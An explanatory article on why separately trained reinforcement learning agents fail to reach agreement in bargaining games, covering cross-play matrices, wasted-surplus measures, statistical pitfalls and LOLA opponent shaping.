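# Why separately trained reinforcement learning agents fail to agree when they bargain

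## Bargaining problems and training by self-play

Two companies may each privately train a software agent to negotiate for them, then have the agents bargain with each other without having discussed how either should behave. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score as feedback. They usually become good at striking deals with the partners they trained with, but they often fail to reach a deal with an agent trained elsewhere, even when many deals would have left both companies better off.

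An agent's principal is the company or person that trains and deploys it. The principal deploys a policy, which is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. During training, the agent receives a number called the reward after each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. A training run is one complete pass through this process from one random starting point, called the seed.

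The principal cannot train its agent against the other company's agent, so it has to supply another opponent. The usual choice is self-play, in which a run trains both sides against each other. In a game with two roles, such as buyer and seller, each run produces one policy for each role. The buyer's principal keeps the buyer policy and discards the seller policy. Researchers also use "self-play" for testing the two policies from one run together. Cross-play means pairing policies from different runs, such as the buyer from one with the seller from another.

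Researchers seldom have access to agents trained by two real companies, so they run the same code with different random seeds and treat the resulting agents as strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a fair substitute in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 variants of one training method for a cooperative game called Yokai and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. Strangers from different variants scored an average of 4.85 together, and strangers from the same variant scored 4.89, which is not a meaningful difference. However, the test covered only one game, in which all players want the same thing. Two real companies would also differ in more than the details of their code, so tests across seeds may well understate how much difficulty their agents would have in reaching agreement.

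### Why every exact split is stable

In game theory, a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players get if they fail to agree.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) proposed modelling the negotiation itself as a game with moves and payoffs. The simplest game in that tradition is the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share of some good, x and y, without seeing the other's number. If x + y is at most 1, each player gets the share it named. Otherwise both get nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

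Take any split that exactly uses up the good, say 0.6 and 0.4. If the first player asks for more, the demands overshoot and it gets 0 instead of 0.6. If it asks for less, it gets less. The same goes for the second player, so the split is an equilibrium. Nothing here depends on the number 0.6: the argument works just as well for 0.5 and 0.5, for 0.9 and 0.1, and for every other pair of positive shares that add up to 1. All these splits are Pareto-optimal too, since nothing is left over. (There is even an equilibrium in which both players demand everything and get nothing, because neither gains by asking for less while the other still claims the lot.)

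A pair of learners can therefore settle on almost any division. If one agent drifts towards asking for 0.4 of the good, its training partner does best by asking for 0.6, and the first agent then does best by staying at 0.4. One run might end there, with 0.6 for the first role and 0.4 for the second, while another ends with the reverse. Both runs look perfect in self-play. But if the first-role agent from the first run bargains with the second-role agent from the second run, each asks for 0.6 and both get nothing. In the opposite pairing, each agent asks for 0.4 and gets it, and a fifth of the good goes to nobody.

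An even split has some support as a solution to this game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes a version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which players in a population make fixed claims of a third, a half or two thirds, and the more successful claims become more common over time. Most starting populations end up with everybody claiming half. But these players evolve together in one population, unlike separately trained agents, and half is such a natural claim only because the two players are in identical positions.

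### Four small games

Whether separately trained agents fail to agree depends largely on the game. The four two-by-two games below illustrate this. In each table, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

| Pure coordination | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the players want to make the same choice and do not care which. People who can talk beforehand do this easily, but agents from separate training runs can fail to match. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each self-play run picks a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

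| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does. In a single round, both therefore defect and get −2 each, when cooperating would have given them −1 each. Over many rounds, the prospect of retaliation can keep both cooperating. The difficulty is the temptation to defect. It is clear what cooperation would be, so two designers who have never met can both aim for the same outcome. Stastny and colleagues pointed out that research on cooperation between learning agents had mostly used games like this one, with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on.

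| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the last two games, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going separately is worth nothing to either. These two games and the demand game are all bargaining problems, meaning that they have several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently.

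In the symmetric version, the friends can toss a coin that both of them see, and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each then expects a payoff of 2.5. No other arrangement has a higher total, and neither friend comes out ahead, so it is hard to think of a reasonable objection. If they instead toss separate coins at home, they end up at the same concert only half the time and expect 1.25 each. Learners do not automatically find the shared-coin solution. Stastny and colleagues noted that one of the learning algorithms they studied would fail in the symmetric game too without modification.

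In the asymmetric version, the same coin toss gives the row player 3 and the column player 1.5 on average. This is a possible compromise, but it is no longer best by every measure. Always choosing Bach gives a higher total (5 against 4.5), while always choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1.5) and makes the payoffs equal. The coin toss gives the highest product of the two payoffs. Each of the three answers rests on a reasonable principle, which a designer can write down as a welfare function, a rule for scoring outcomes for both players at once. Two companies acting in good faith could therefore choose different welfare functions.

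Asymmetry alone does not guarantee a dispute. The hard cases are those where more than one outcome is defensible. Stastny and colleagues also considered a game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second equilibrium, which is Pareto-optimal, but no impartial way of scoring outcomes would favour it, because its total is far lower, its payoffs are more unequal and its worse-off player gets less.

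### The lever game

Researchers had already studied separately trained agents in games where everyone shares the same reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Both earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one lever and earn 1 point. Strangers have no reason to prefer any lever, so they can only pick at random, and they earn 0.1 points on average.

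Suppose one lever now pays 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained together by self-play avoid it because they earn more by settling on any of the other nine. Two separately trained agents who guess among those nine earn about 0.11 on average, but they earn 0.9 if both choose the lever that pays less. That lever is the safe choice for them because it is the only one they can both pick out independently.

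The other nine are interchangeable, but a run still has to pick one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that nothing in the training objective records which one was picked. The result is a convention, which *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that one needs to know only to coordinate with them, such as whether they are speaking English or French.

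Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, prevents agents from forming such a convention. In each training episode, the algorithm shuffles the interchangeable parts of the game separately for each agent. If an agent has learned to pull "lever 3", its partner may now pull any of the nine equal levers, so the agent earns a ninth of a point on average. The shuffling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever because no other lever is interchangeable with it. If J is the expected reward of a pair of policies, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the lever game, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed completely with partners they had not trained with, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

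Other-play can fail even in cooperative games, the setting it was designed for. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several equally good solutions that are incompatible with one another, and separate runs again choose among them arbitrarily. They suspected that this explained the 8-point gap between self-play and cross-play that remained under other-play in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Separate training causes trouble where a task allows several incompatible habits, so some tasks hardly need a remedy. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run.

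Other-play does not help with bargaining problems. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, swapping the labels B and S changes the payoffs, so the game stays the same only if the labels are left as they are. Other-play then amounts to ordinary self-play. There is also no shared reward J to maximise. A designer could maximise the sum of the two payoffs, but that selects Bach, and the company that prefers Stravinsky has no particular reason to use the same objective.

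Another approach is to build flexible agents, which accept any Pareto-optimal outcome. This works in a pure coordination game, where every match is equally good, because two agents can choose at random until they match and then repeat that choice. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, explains that when the players rank the options differently, a flexible agent can be exploited by one that insists on its favourite. Suppose the row agent is flexible and the column agent always plays S. They eventually match on S, and from then on the row agent gets 2 a round instead of the 4 it would get if they matched on B. If the row agent's principal foresees this and builds an agent that always plays B, the two agents never match and both get nothing.

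### Schelling's house sale

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who would like to pay $16,000. Suppose the buyer is an agent for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, they have to take the offer or lose the sale, and the buyer wins. But if the seller has already committed to $19,000, there is no sale, although a price in between would have suited both.

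Schelling also considered people who bargain by letter, where an offer is binding once signed but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and both are then "bound to incompatible positions". Training an agent offline is much like posting such a letter. The draft argued that a learned policy implicitly commits to some trade-off between its principal's interests and the other side's, and that two such commitments can clash just as the two signed offers do.

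Trained agents are, if anything, worse off than Schelling's buyer, who commits himself on purpose and benefits because the seller can see the commitment. Schelling argued that the tactic needlessly gives up flexibility unless the commitment is evident to the other party. Self-play can commit an agent to a 60 per cent share without anyone having decided on it, and the other company's agent, already trained, cannot take that commitment into account. The principal therefore risks deadlock without gaining bargaining power.

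Stastny and colleagues looked for earlier work that might have exposed the problem, and the closest they found was *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). In that study, agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, each knowing only what the items were worth to itself. They took turns making proposals for between 4 and 10 rounds, and got nothing if they ran out of time. Self-interested agents that could see each other's proposals did well, with the middle half of results between 81% and 95% of the highest possible joint reward. But the agents in each pair had trained together. Cao and colleagues repeated the training with 20 seeds and averaged the results, and Stastny and colleagues noted in their draft that the study never paired agents from different runs.

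Cao and colleagues also trained one agent with a community of ten others, but again tested it only with partners it had met in training. One of their measurements hints at what cross-play might have shown. In a community that had learned to send messages made of arbitrary symbols, they compared how different members used those symbols with the same fixed partner. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, so even agents that shared a partner in a single run had little in common in how they used the symbols.

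## How cross-play matrices and wasted surplus measure the failure

Cao and colleagues could have looked for this failure by pairing every first-role agent from their 20 runs with every second-role agent. The results of such a test form a cross-play matrix. With n runs, the matrix is n by n, and cell (i, j) holds the average payoffs when player 1 from run i meets player 2 from run j. The diagonal cells, where i = j, hold the self-play results, and all other cells hold cross-play results.

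Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues built early tables of this kind in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using agents whose training differed only in the random seed. In their laser tag game, players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. Agents paired with a partner from a different training run earned 34% less combined reward on the smallest map, and 72% less on the largest, than agents paired with the partner they had trained with. In a game where players only gathered apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because the players had nothing to coordinate.

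Each cell of those tables holds one number, the sum of the two players' rewards. Hu and colleagues also used one number per cell for Hanabi, which loses nothing because Hanabi players share a single score. A bargaining matrix needs both payoffs, since a total of 10 could mean 5 each or 9 and 1. (With more than two players, a full table soon becomes unmanageable. Researchers who study the seven-player board game Diplomacy often test one agent against six copies of another instead.)

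### Three runs of a demand game

Suppose a researcher trains three pairs of agents on the Nash demand game with 10 units to divide. Players 1 and 2 learn to ask for 6 and 4 in run A, 5 and 5 in run B, and 4 and 6 in run C. The matrix looks like this, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 from A (asks 4) | Player 2 from B (asks 5) | Player 2 from C (asks 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from A (asks 6) | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
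| Player 1 from B (asks 5) | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 from C (asks 4) | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |

On the diagonal, the agents share all 10 units. In the three cells above it, their demands add up to more than 10, so they reach no deal and waste the whole good. In the three cells below it, they reach a deal but leave one unit unclaimed in two cells and two units in the third, wasting 10%, 10% and 20%. On average, the six cross-play pairs waste 57% of the good.

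No pair comes near that average, so it is more informative to say that half the pairs clash and the other half waste 13% between them. The two problems also look different to a principal. After a clash, both companies know they have lost a deal. When player 1 from run B meets player 2 from run A, each gets exactly what it asked for, so the companies may never notice the missing unit.

The matrix is not symmetric. Cell (A, B) is a clash, while (B, A) is a deal worth 9 units, because the two cells involve four different policies. Researchers on cooperative games often combine such cells. For example, *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) defines the cross-play score of two runs as the average over both role orders. That is a reasonable summary when everyone shares one reward. Here it would give a total of 4.5 for A and B, 4.5 for B and C, and 4 for A and C, as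 if every pair reached about half a deal, although no game ends that way.

Swapping roles can make just as large a difference with trained agents. Stastny and colleagues paired agents trained to maximise total payoff with agents trained to avoid inequality, in a game where players collect coins on a grid. On a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result, the pairing scored 0.12 in one role order and 0.92 when the roles were swapped.

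A bargaining matrix can also help check whether training reached a Nash equilibrium. If a run did, no player 1 from another run can earn more against its player 2 than its own player 1 does. Player 1's payoff should therefore be highest on the diagonal in every column, and player 2's should be highest on the diagonal in every row, as they are in the table above. A clearly higher payoff off the diagonal means that training stopped short of an equilibrium.

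### The wasted-surplus rate

The percentages in the example come from a formula that works for any game with a known disagreement point:

wasted-surplus rate = 1 − (realised total − disagreement total) / (largest total − disagreement total)

Each total is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The rate is 0 when a pair achieves the largest possible total and 1 when it does no better than it would without an agreement.

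Lanctot and colleagues used a simpler measure, the average proportional loss, and research on pricing algorithms uses a similar one. If D is the mean of the diagonal cells and O is the mean of the others, the loss is (D − O)/D. In the three-run example it also comes to 57%, but only because a failed negotiation there is worth nothing. If each player received an extra 100 units whether or not they reached a deal, the proportional loss would drop to under 3%, although the agents would clash as often as before and the wasted-surplus rate would stay at 57%. The proportional loss also takes the agents' own self-play as its target, so it can be smaller for agents that bargain badly even with their training partners.

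Papers do not routinely report the wasted-surplus rate, so readers often have to compute it from the payoffs. They can do so for the March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues, who trained 40 pairs of agents with one learning algorithm on a repeated version of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Coordinating on Bach gives payoffs of (4, 1), and coordinating on Stravinsky gives (2, 2). The two players' average payoffs were 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play, and 1.30 and 0.70 in 40 randomly drawn cross-play pairs. Since the largest possible total is 5, the agents wasted 19% of the available surplus in self-play and 60% in cross-play.

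The 19% is misleading because of how the formula defines waste. Two agents that always meet at the Stravinsky concert get (2, 2), a total of 4 out of a possible 5, so the formula counts 20% as wasted. The pair in the demand game that left two units unclaimed got the same figure. But (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal, so nothing is left over here. The formula measures waste against the highest total payoff, but maximizing the total is one of the principles the two companies might disagree on.

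It also depends on the units. Doubling all the column player's payoffs changes nobody's preferences, but it turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 2) and (2, 4). Both now total 6, and the 20% has disappeared. The same trick helps with the draft's results, because after doubling, every efficient mixture of the two concerts also totals 6 and any shortfall is real waste. Recomputed in this way, the waste is about 10% in self-play and 55% in cross-play. Nearly half of the apparent waste in self-play therefore came from the formula's preference for Bach, while the failure in cross-play is almost as large as before. (This works because the efficient outcomes of this game lie on a straight line. In most games, no change of units would make all of them equal.)

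Some studies instead report the share of the surplus that the players achieved. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which pairs language models in negotiations, gives a "joint efficiency" for self-play and cross-play. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips, then divided each group's gains by the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off than at the start. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% and groups of agents built on 2024 language models achieved 62%, so they wasted 41% and 38% respectively.

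The language-model agents and the people bargained differently despite their similar figures. The agents made cautious, generous offers, which the other players usually accepted. People made offers closer to ordinary ideas of fairness, and the other players rejected these more often. A single rate does not show this difference, just as the 57% in the demand game does not separate clashes from under-claiming.

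### Scoring with several welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues wanted to compare games without choosing one welfare function as the correct one. Their NormalizedScore uses a set of welfare functions, W. For each function w in the set, it measures how far a pair of policies π got from the disagreement outcome d towards the best score that w allows. It then keeps the highest of these results:

NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(d)] / [best possible w − w(d)]

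If W contains the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff, their best possible values in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are 5 and 2, respectively.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Share of best total | Share of best worse-off payoff | NormalizedScore | Wasted-surplus rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Alternating | 3, 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 10% |
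| Never matching | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Stravinsky now gets full marks, which repairs the flaw in the wasted-surplus rate. But alternating between the concerts loses a tenth of a point, although it is just as efficient, because neither function in the set ranks it first. Adding the product of the two payoffs to W would raise its score to 1. The score therefore depends on which principles the researcher thought to include. (Stastny and colleagues' own set for this game paired total payoff with a function that subtracts a penalty for inequality, so their scores are not exactly those in the table.)

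The score also doesn't show how much each player got, which only the payoff pairs show. Agreeing on Bach and agreeing on Stravinsky both score 1, but the row player gets twice as much from Bach. An agent that gives in to every partner could therefore have a perfect cross-play score while its principal gets a bad deal every time.

The overall score can also depend on whether the researcher averages the pairs' scores or their payoffs. If half the pairs in a matrix end up at (4, 1) and half at (2, 2), the average of their scores is 1. Averaging the payoffs first gives (3, 1.5), which scores 0.9.

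Both measures need a disagreement point. The rules of the demand game supply one, but in longer games the researcher has to decide what counts as failure. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stastny and colleagues' appendix gives the payoffs of joint defection as −3 each, while the payoff table in their draft gives −2 each. If the experiments used the table's payoffs but took the disagreement point from the appendix, two agents that always defect would score 0.5 instead of 0. This probably made little difference to their results, because the agents typically cooperated in that game.

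### Sorting runs into conventions

A large matrix is easier to understand once the researcher has grouped the runs by the convention they follow. *ConventionPlay* does this for fully cooperative games, using the matrix alone. Each row shows how well one run does with every partner, so a clustering algorithm can group runs with similar rows. A second method gives each run a degree of membership in each of a few conventions and adjusts these until they reproduce the matrix as closely as possible. Both methods require the researcher to specify the number of conventions.

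An earlier version of *ConventionPlay* gives an explicit test for whether two runs share a convention. They do if their score when paired is no more than a small margin ε below the lower of their two self-play scores, and they follow different conventions if it is at least a larger margin δ below. That version also warns that real runs may not divide into such clear groups. Run 1 may work well with run 2, and run 2 with run 3, while runs 1 and 3 fail together. This could easily happen if run 2's agent is flexible enough to work with partners that cannot work with each other.

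These methods assume that the matrix is symmetric, with one shared score in each cell. A game with distinct roles can fit this assumption if we assign the roles at random and let each policy see which role it has. But this averages the two role orders, so runs A and B in the demand game would again look half compatible. A test for bargaining has to check both orders and both players' payoffs. Two runs share a convention if each player gets roughly what it got in self-play, whichever run supplies player 1. By this test, A, B and C follow three different conventions.

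Sorting runs by how they divide the surplus in self-play is not a reliable substitute for cross-play. Two runs may both learn to alternate between Bach and Stravinsky, with the same average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, while one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky. Paired with each other, their agents go to different concerts every time and get nothing. In the demand game, runs with slightly different divisions can also fail to agree. If one run settles on 6 and 4 and another on 5.9 and 4.1, the agents' demands exceed the surplus in one role order and waste only 1% of it in the other.

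### Counting runs instead of pairs

Ten training runs fill 90 cross-play cells, but only the runs are independent. Each run appears in 18 of the cells, so one run with an unusual convention affects a fifth of the data. Graham (2019), in *Dyadic Regression*, notes that analysts who ignore this kind of overlap typically get standard errors that are too small.

Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, used a simple model to calculate the effect of treating pairs as independent. Each entry has one type with probability 1/5 and another with probability 4/5, and two entries match if they have the same type. If the entries are agents and the types are conventions, a match is a successful deal, and the true success rate is 68%. With 40 entries, there are 780 pairs, and a 95% confidence interval that treats them as independent contains the true rate only 31% of the time. With 160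 entries and 12,720 pairs, that share falls to 16%, because the interval shrinks much faster than the real uncertainty. Intervals from methods that treat the entry as the unit contain the true rate 93% to 94% of the time.

One such method is the jackknife, which deletes one run at a time, along with its row and column, and measures how much the average changes. Another repeatedly draws runs at random with replacement, rebuilds the matrix from each draw, and measures the spread of the averages. A researcher with plenty of runs can also use each run in only one pair, so that no two results share an agent.

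The interval and the number of training runs matter when someone wants to predict how future agents from the same training method will fare. If two companies have each trained one agent and only want to know how those two will bargain with each other, they can let them play and don't need an interval.

A single training run can also shift the average considerably. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each method. When they added other-play to their basic training method, the cross-play average was 15.3 points out of 25 for all twelve agents and 18.3 without the worst one, so the worst agent must have averaged only about half a point with its partners.

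Leaving out the worst run makes sense if that agent never learned to play, but in a bargaining study the worst run may have learned a good but unusual split. Suppose nine runs of the demand game settle on 5 and 5, and a tenth settles on 7 and 3. The average waste in cross-play is 12%, all of it in pairs that involve the tenth run. If the researcher drops that run, the measured waste falls to zero and the results no longer show the problem.

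Researchers also select runs before they build the matrix. When Stastny and colleagues trained agents to maximise total payoff in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded runs in which both agents learned to choose Stravinsky, the egalitarian outcome. This keeps the comparison between principles clean, but the discarded agents might well have agreed with partners trained to avoid inequality, so the remaining results probably overstate how often agents with different principles fail to agree. In the coin-collecting game, they discarded runs of one algorithm in which neither agent learned to pick up coins, which removes failures unrelated to bargaining.

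The researchers also tuned the settings of their learning algorithms for the best results in self-play, as real companies probably would. The diagonal of the matrix therefore shows the agents under the conditions used for tuning, and some of the gap between self-play and cross-play may come from that tuning.

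## Identical learners that settle on different splits

Tuning can explain only part of the gap between self-play and cross-play, because runs with identical settings can all do well in self-play and still be incompatible. The clearest example comes from Stastny and colleagues' March 2021 draft, in an experiment with repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The agents learned with LOLA, an algorithm that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* to help self-interested learners cooperate.

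### The LOLA update

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that define the two players' policies. V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards the players can expect from those policies, with later rounds counting for slightly less. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, repeatedly changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇₁V₁ for player 1, and δ is the size of the step:

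θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

This update treats the other player as fixed, although that player is learning too. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, barely better than the −2 they would get if both always defected.

A LOLA agent instead maximises the reward it would get after its partner's next learning step. It predicts that the partner will take a naive step of size η, which changes θ₂ by η∇₂V₂. For small steps, this leads to the following update:

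θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first part is the naive update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in player 2's policy would affect player 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. (The ᵀ only arranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied.) Their product gives the change in player 1's policy that will make player 2's next step benefit player 1.

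In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can encourage its partner to cooperate by cooperating only with partners that cooperate, since its partner then earns more by cooperating. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 each would get if both always cooperated.

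The exact version of the update requires the partner's parameters and rewards. A company has these when it trains both sides in self-play, but not when its agent faces another company's. In Stastny and colleagues' tests, learning had also stopped by the time agents from different runs met, so neither agent could influence how the other learned.

### What an agent can do with one round of memory

The agents in the draft remembered only the previous round. Each agent's policy consists of five probabilities: the chance of choosing Bach in the first round, and the chance of choosing it after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

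Two agents have to be predictable to match in every round, because agents that randomise separately will sometimes choose different concerts. With one round of memory, they can keep choosing Bach, keep choosing Stravinsky, or alternate. They cannot follow a pattern such as two rounds of Bach and then one of Stravinsky, because after a round of Bach they cannot tell whether it was the first or the second.

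Almost all the self-play results were close to the payoffs of these three patterns, (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1.5), which Stastny and colleagues attributed to the agents' short memory. Sufficiently patient agents with longer memories could sustain many other mixtures of the two concerts, so they would have more splits to settle on and more ways to be incompatible.

### How often the agents clashed

The average payoffs reveal how often the agents failed to match. Let p be the share of rounds in which both chose Bach and q the share in which both chose Stravinsky. The row player gets 4 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, while the column player gets 1 and 2. In self-play, the averages were 2.69 and 1.34, so:

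4p + 2q = 2.69

p + 2q = 1.34

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3p = 1.35, so p is 0.45 and q is about 0.445. The agents therefore clashed in the remaining 10% or so of rounds. The cross-play averages of 1.30 and 0.70 give p = 0.20 and q = 0.25, which leaves clashes in 55% of rounds. (If the averages give less weight to later rounds, as the training objective did, these shares do too.)

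| | Average payoffs | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.69, 1.34 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Cross-play | 1.30, 0.70 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Separate coin tosses | 1.50, 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last row shows what two players would get if each tossed its own coin in every round. The trained agents did no better when paired with partners from other runs.

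The 55% figure is rough because it comes from only 40 of the 1,560 possible cross-play pairs among 40 runs. If most pairs either match nearly every time or clash nearly every time, a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if some runs appear in several pairs. The true rate could well be 40% or 70%, but either would be far above the rate in self-play.

### How the starting point selects a convention

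Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use the term "basin of attraction" for the set of starting policies from which learning leads to a particular equilibrium. A single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is enough to show how this works. Suppose the row player chooses Bach with probability x and the column player with probability y. Their expected payoffs are:

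V₁ = 4xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y)

V₂ = xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y)

The row player's gradient is 6y − 2, so a naive row player moves towards Bach whenever y is above 1/3. The column player's gradient is 3x − 2, so it moves towards Bach whenever x is above 2/3. A pair that starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 ends up at Bach, while one that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 ends up at Stravinsky.

LOLA's extra term adds 3η(6x − 2) to the row player's gradient and 6η(3y − 2) to the column player's. If x and y both start at 0.5, the added terms are 3η and −3η, which push the row player towards Bach and the column player towards Stravinsky. Each is pushed towards its own favourite because a naive partner would learn to give way.

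But the partner is another LOLA agent, which is leaning the other way. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape its partner without allowing for the partner's attempts to shape it. They also tested LOLA on Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A version using a small-step approximation learned to crash, whereas a version without it learned to swerve when η was large. LOLA can therefore fail even between agents that trained together, which may explain some of the clashes in self-play.

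In the repeated game, each agent adjusts five probabilities instead of one, so the basins are harder to describe. But Stastny and colleagues computed the gradients from a formula instead of estimating them from sampled games, so the random starting policies are the only part of the procedure that would lead one run to Bach and another to Stravinsky.

Two companies could start with agents that behave identically and still have this problem. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gave two neural networks the same design and the same behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but different internal weights. After a single LOLA update, the two networks behaved very differently. Zhao and colleagues also showed that expressing the same policy with different parameters can change which equilibrium LOLA reaches. They did not test this in a bargaining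 problem, but the update is the same there.

### Whether the agents punish strangers

The draft suggests that punishment is a further reason for the clashes. If LOLA produces strategies like tit-for-tat in this game too, an agent may punish any departure from the pattern it learned. It would then punish a partner from another run for following a different pattern, and the partner may punish it in return.

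This is only a possibility. Stastny and colleagues showed that runs reached different agreements and that agents from different runs often failed to match. They did not report the learned probabilities, which would show how each agent responds to a mismatch.

Punishment is not needed to explain the clash rate. In self-play, the agents spent about as many rounds at Bach as at Stravinsky. If they ignored their partners entirely, and those that alternated were equally likely to start with either concert, agents from two random runs would choose different concerts about 50% of the time. The measured clash rate of 55% is well within the margin of error.

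In this game, punishment can also look the same as stubbornness. The final paper by Stastny and colleagues gives the example of a norm under which both players always choose Bach and respond to any departure by continuing to choose Bach. A partner that chooses Stravinsky gets nothing, although the other agent hasn't changed its behaviour.

The paper also proves that harsher policies can be optimal in self-play. An agent following such a policy responds to the first departure by permanently switching to the action that most limits the other player's payoff. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, that action is Bach for the row player and Stravinsky for the column player. Two agents that punished each other this way would never match again. The proof does not show that LOLA learns such policies.

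Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma show that a readiness to punish does not by itself stop separately trained agents from cooperating. Foerster and colleagues' agents learned to retaliate in that game, yet when Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA agents from different runs, all the pairs cooperated. Agents playing tit-for-tat start by cooperating, whichever run they come from, so two of them never give each other a reason to retaliate. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, an agent that follows its own convention can break its partner's in the first round.

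This success in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on using simple policies. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA agents with neural-network policies often learned to defect unconditionally, even against the agents they trained with.

### Newer opponent-shaping methods

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later repeated parts of this comparison with DUOS, a successor to LOLA in which a neural network learns the update rule. DUOS agents keep learning while they play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies from the same training run cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and pairs from different runs developed similarly.

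In Chicken, DUOS mostly crashed when it played against two other methods, SHAPER and M-FOS. This resembles the failure in Bach or Stravinsky, since each driver prefers a different equilibrium. But SHAPER and M-FOS also had the two lowest scores in Chicken when they played copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggested that these methods had learned mainly to exploit, because they trained only against naive learners. The crashes are therefore weak evidence of what happens when two agents have each learned a workable convention. Testing that would require pairing DUOS agents trained on Chicken in different runs.

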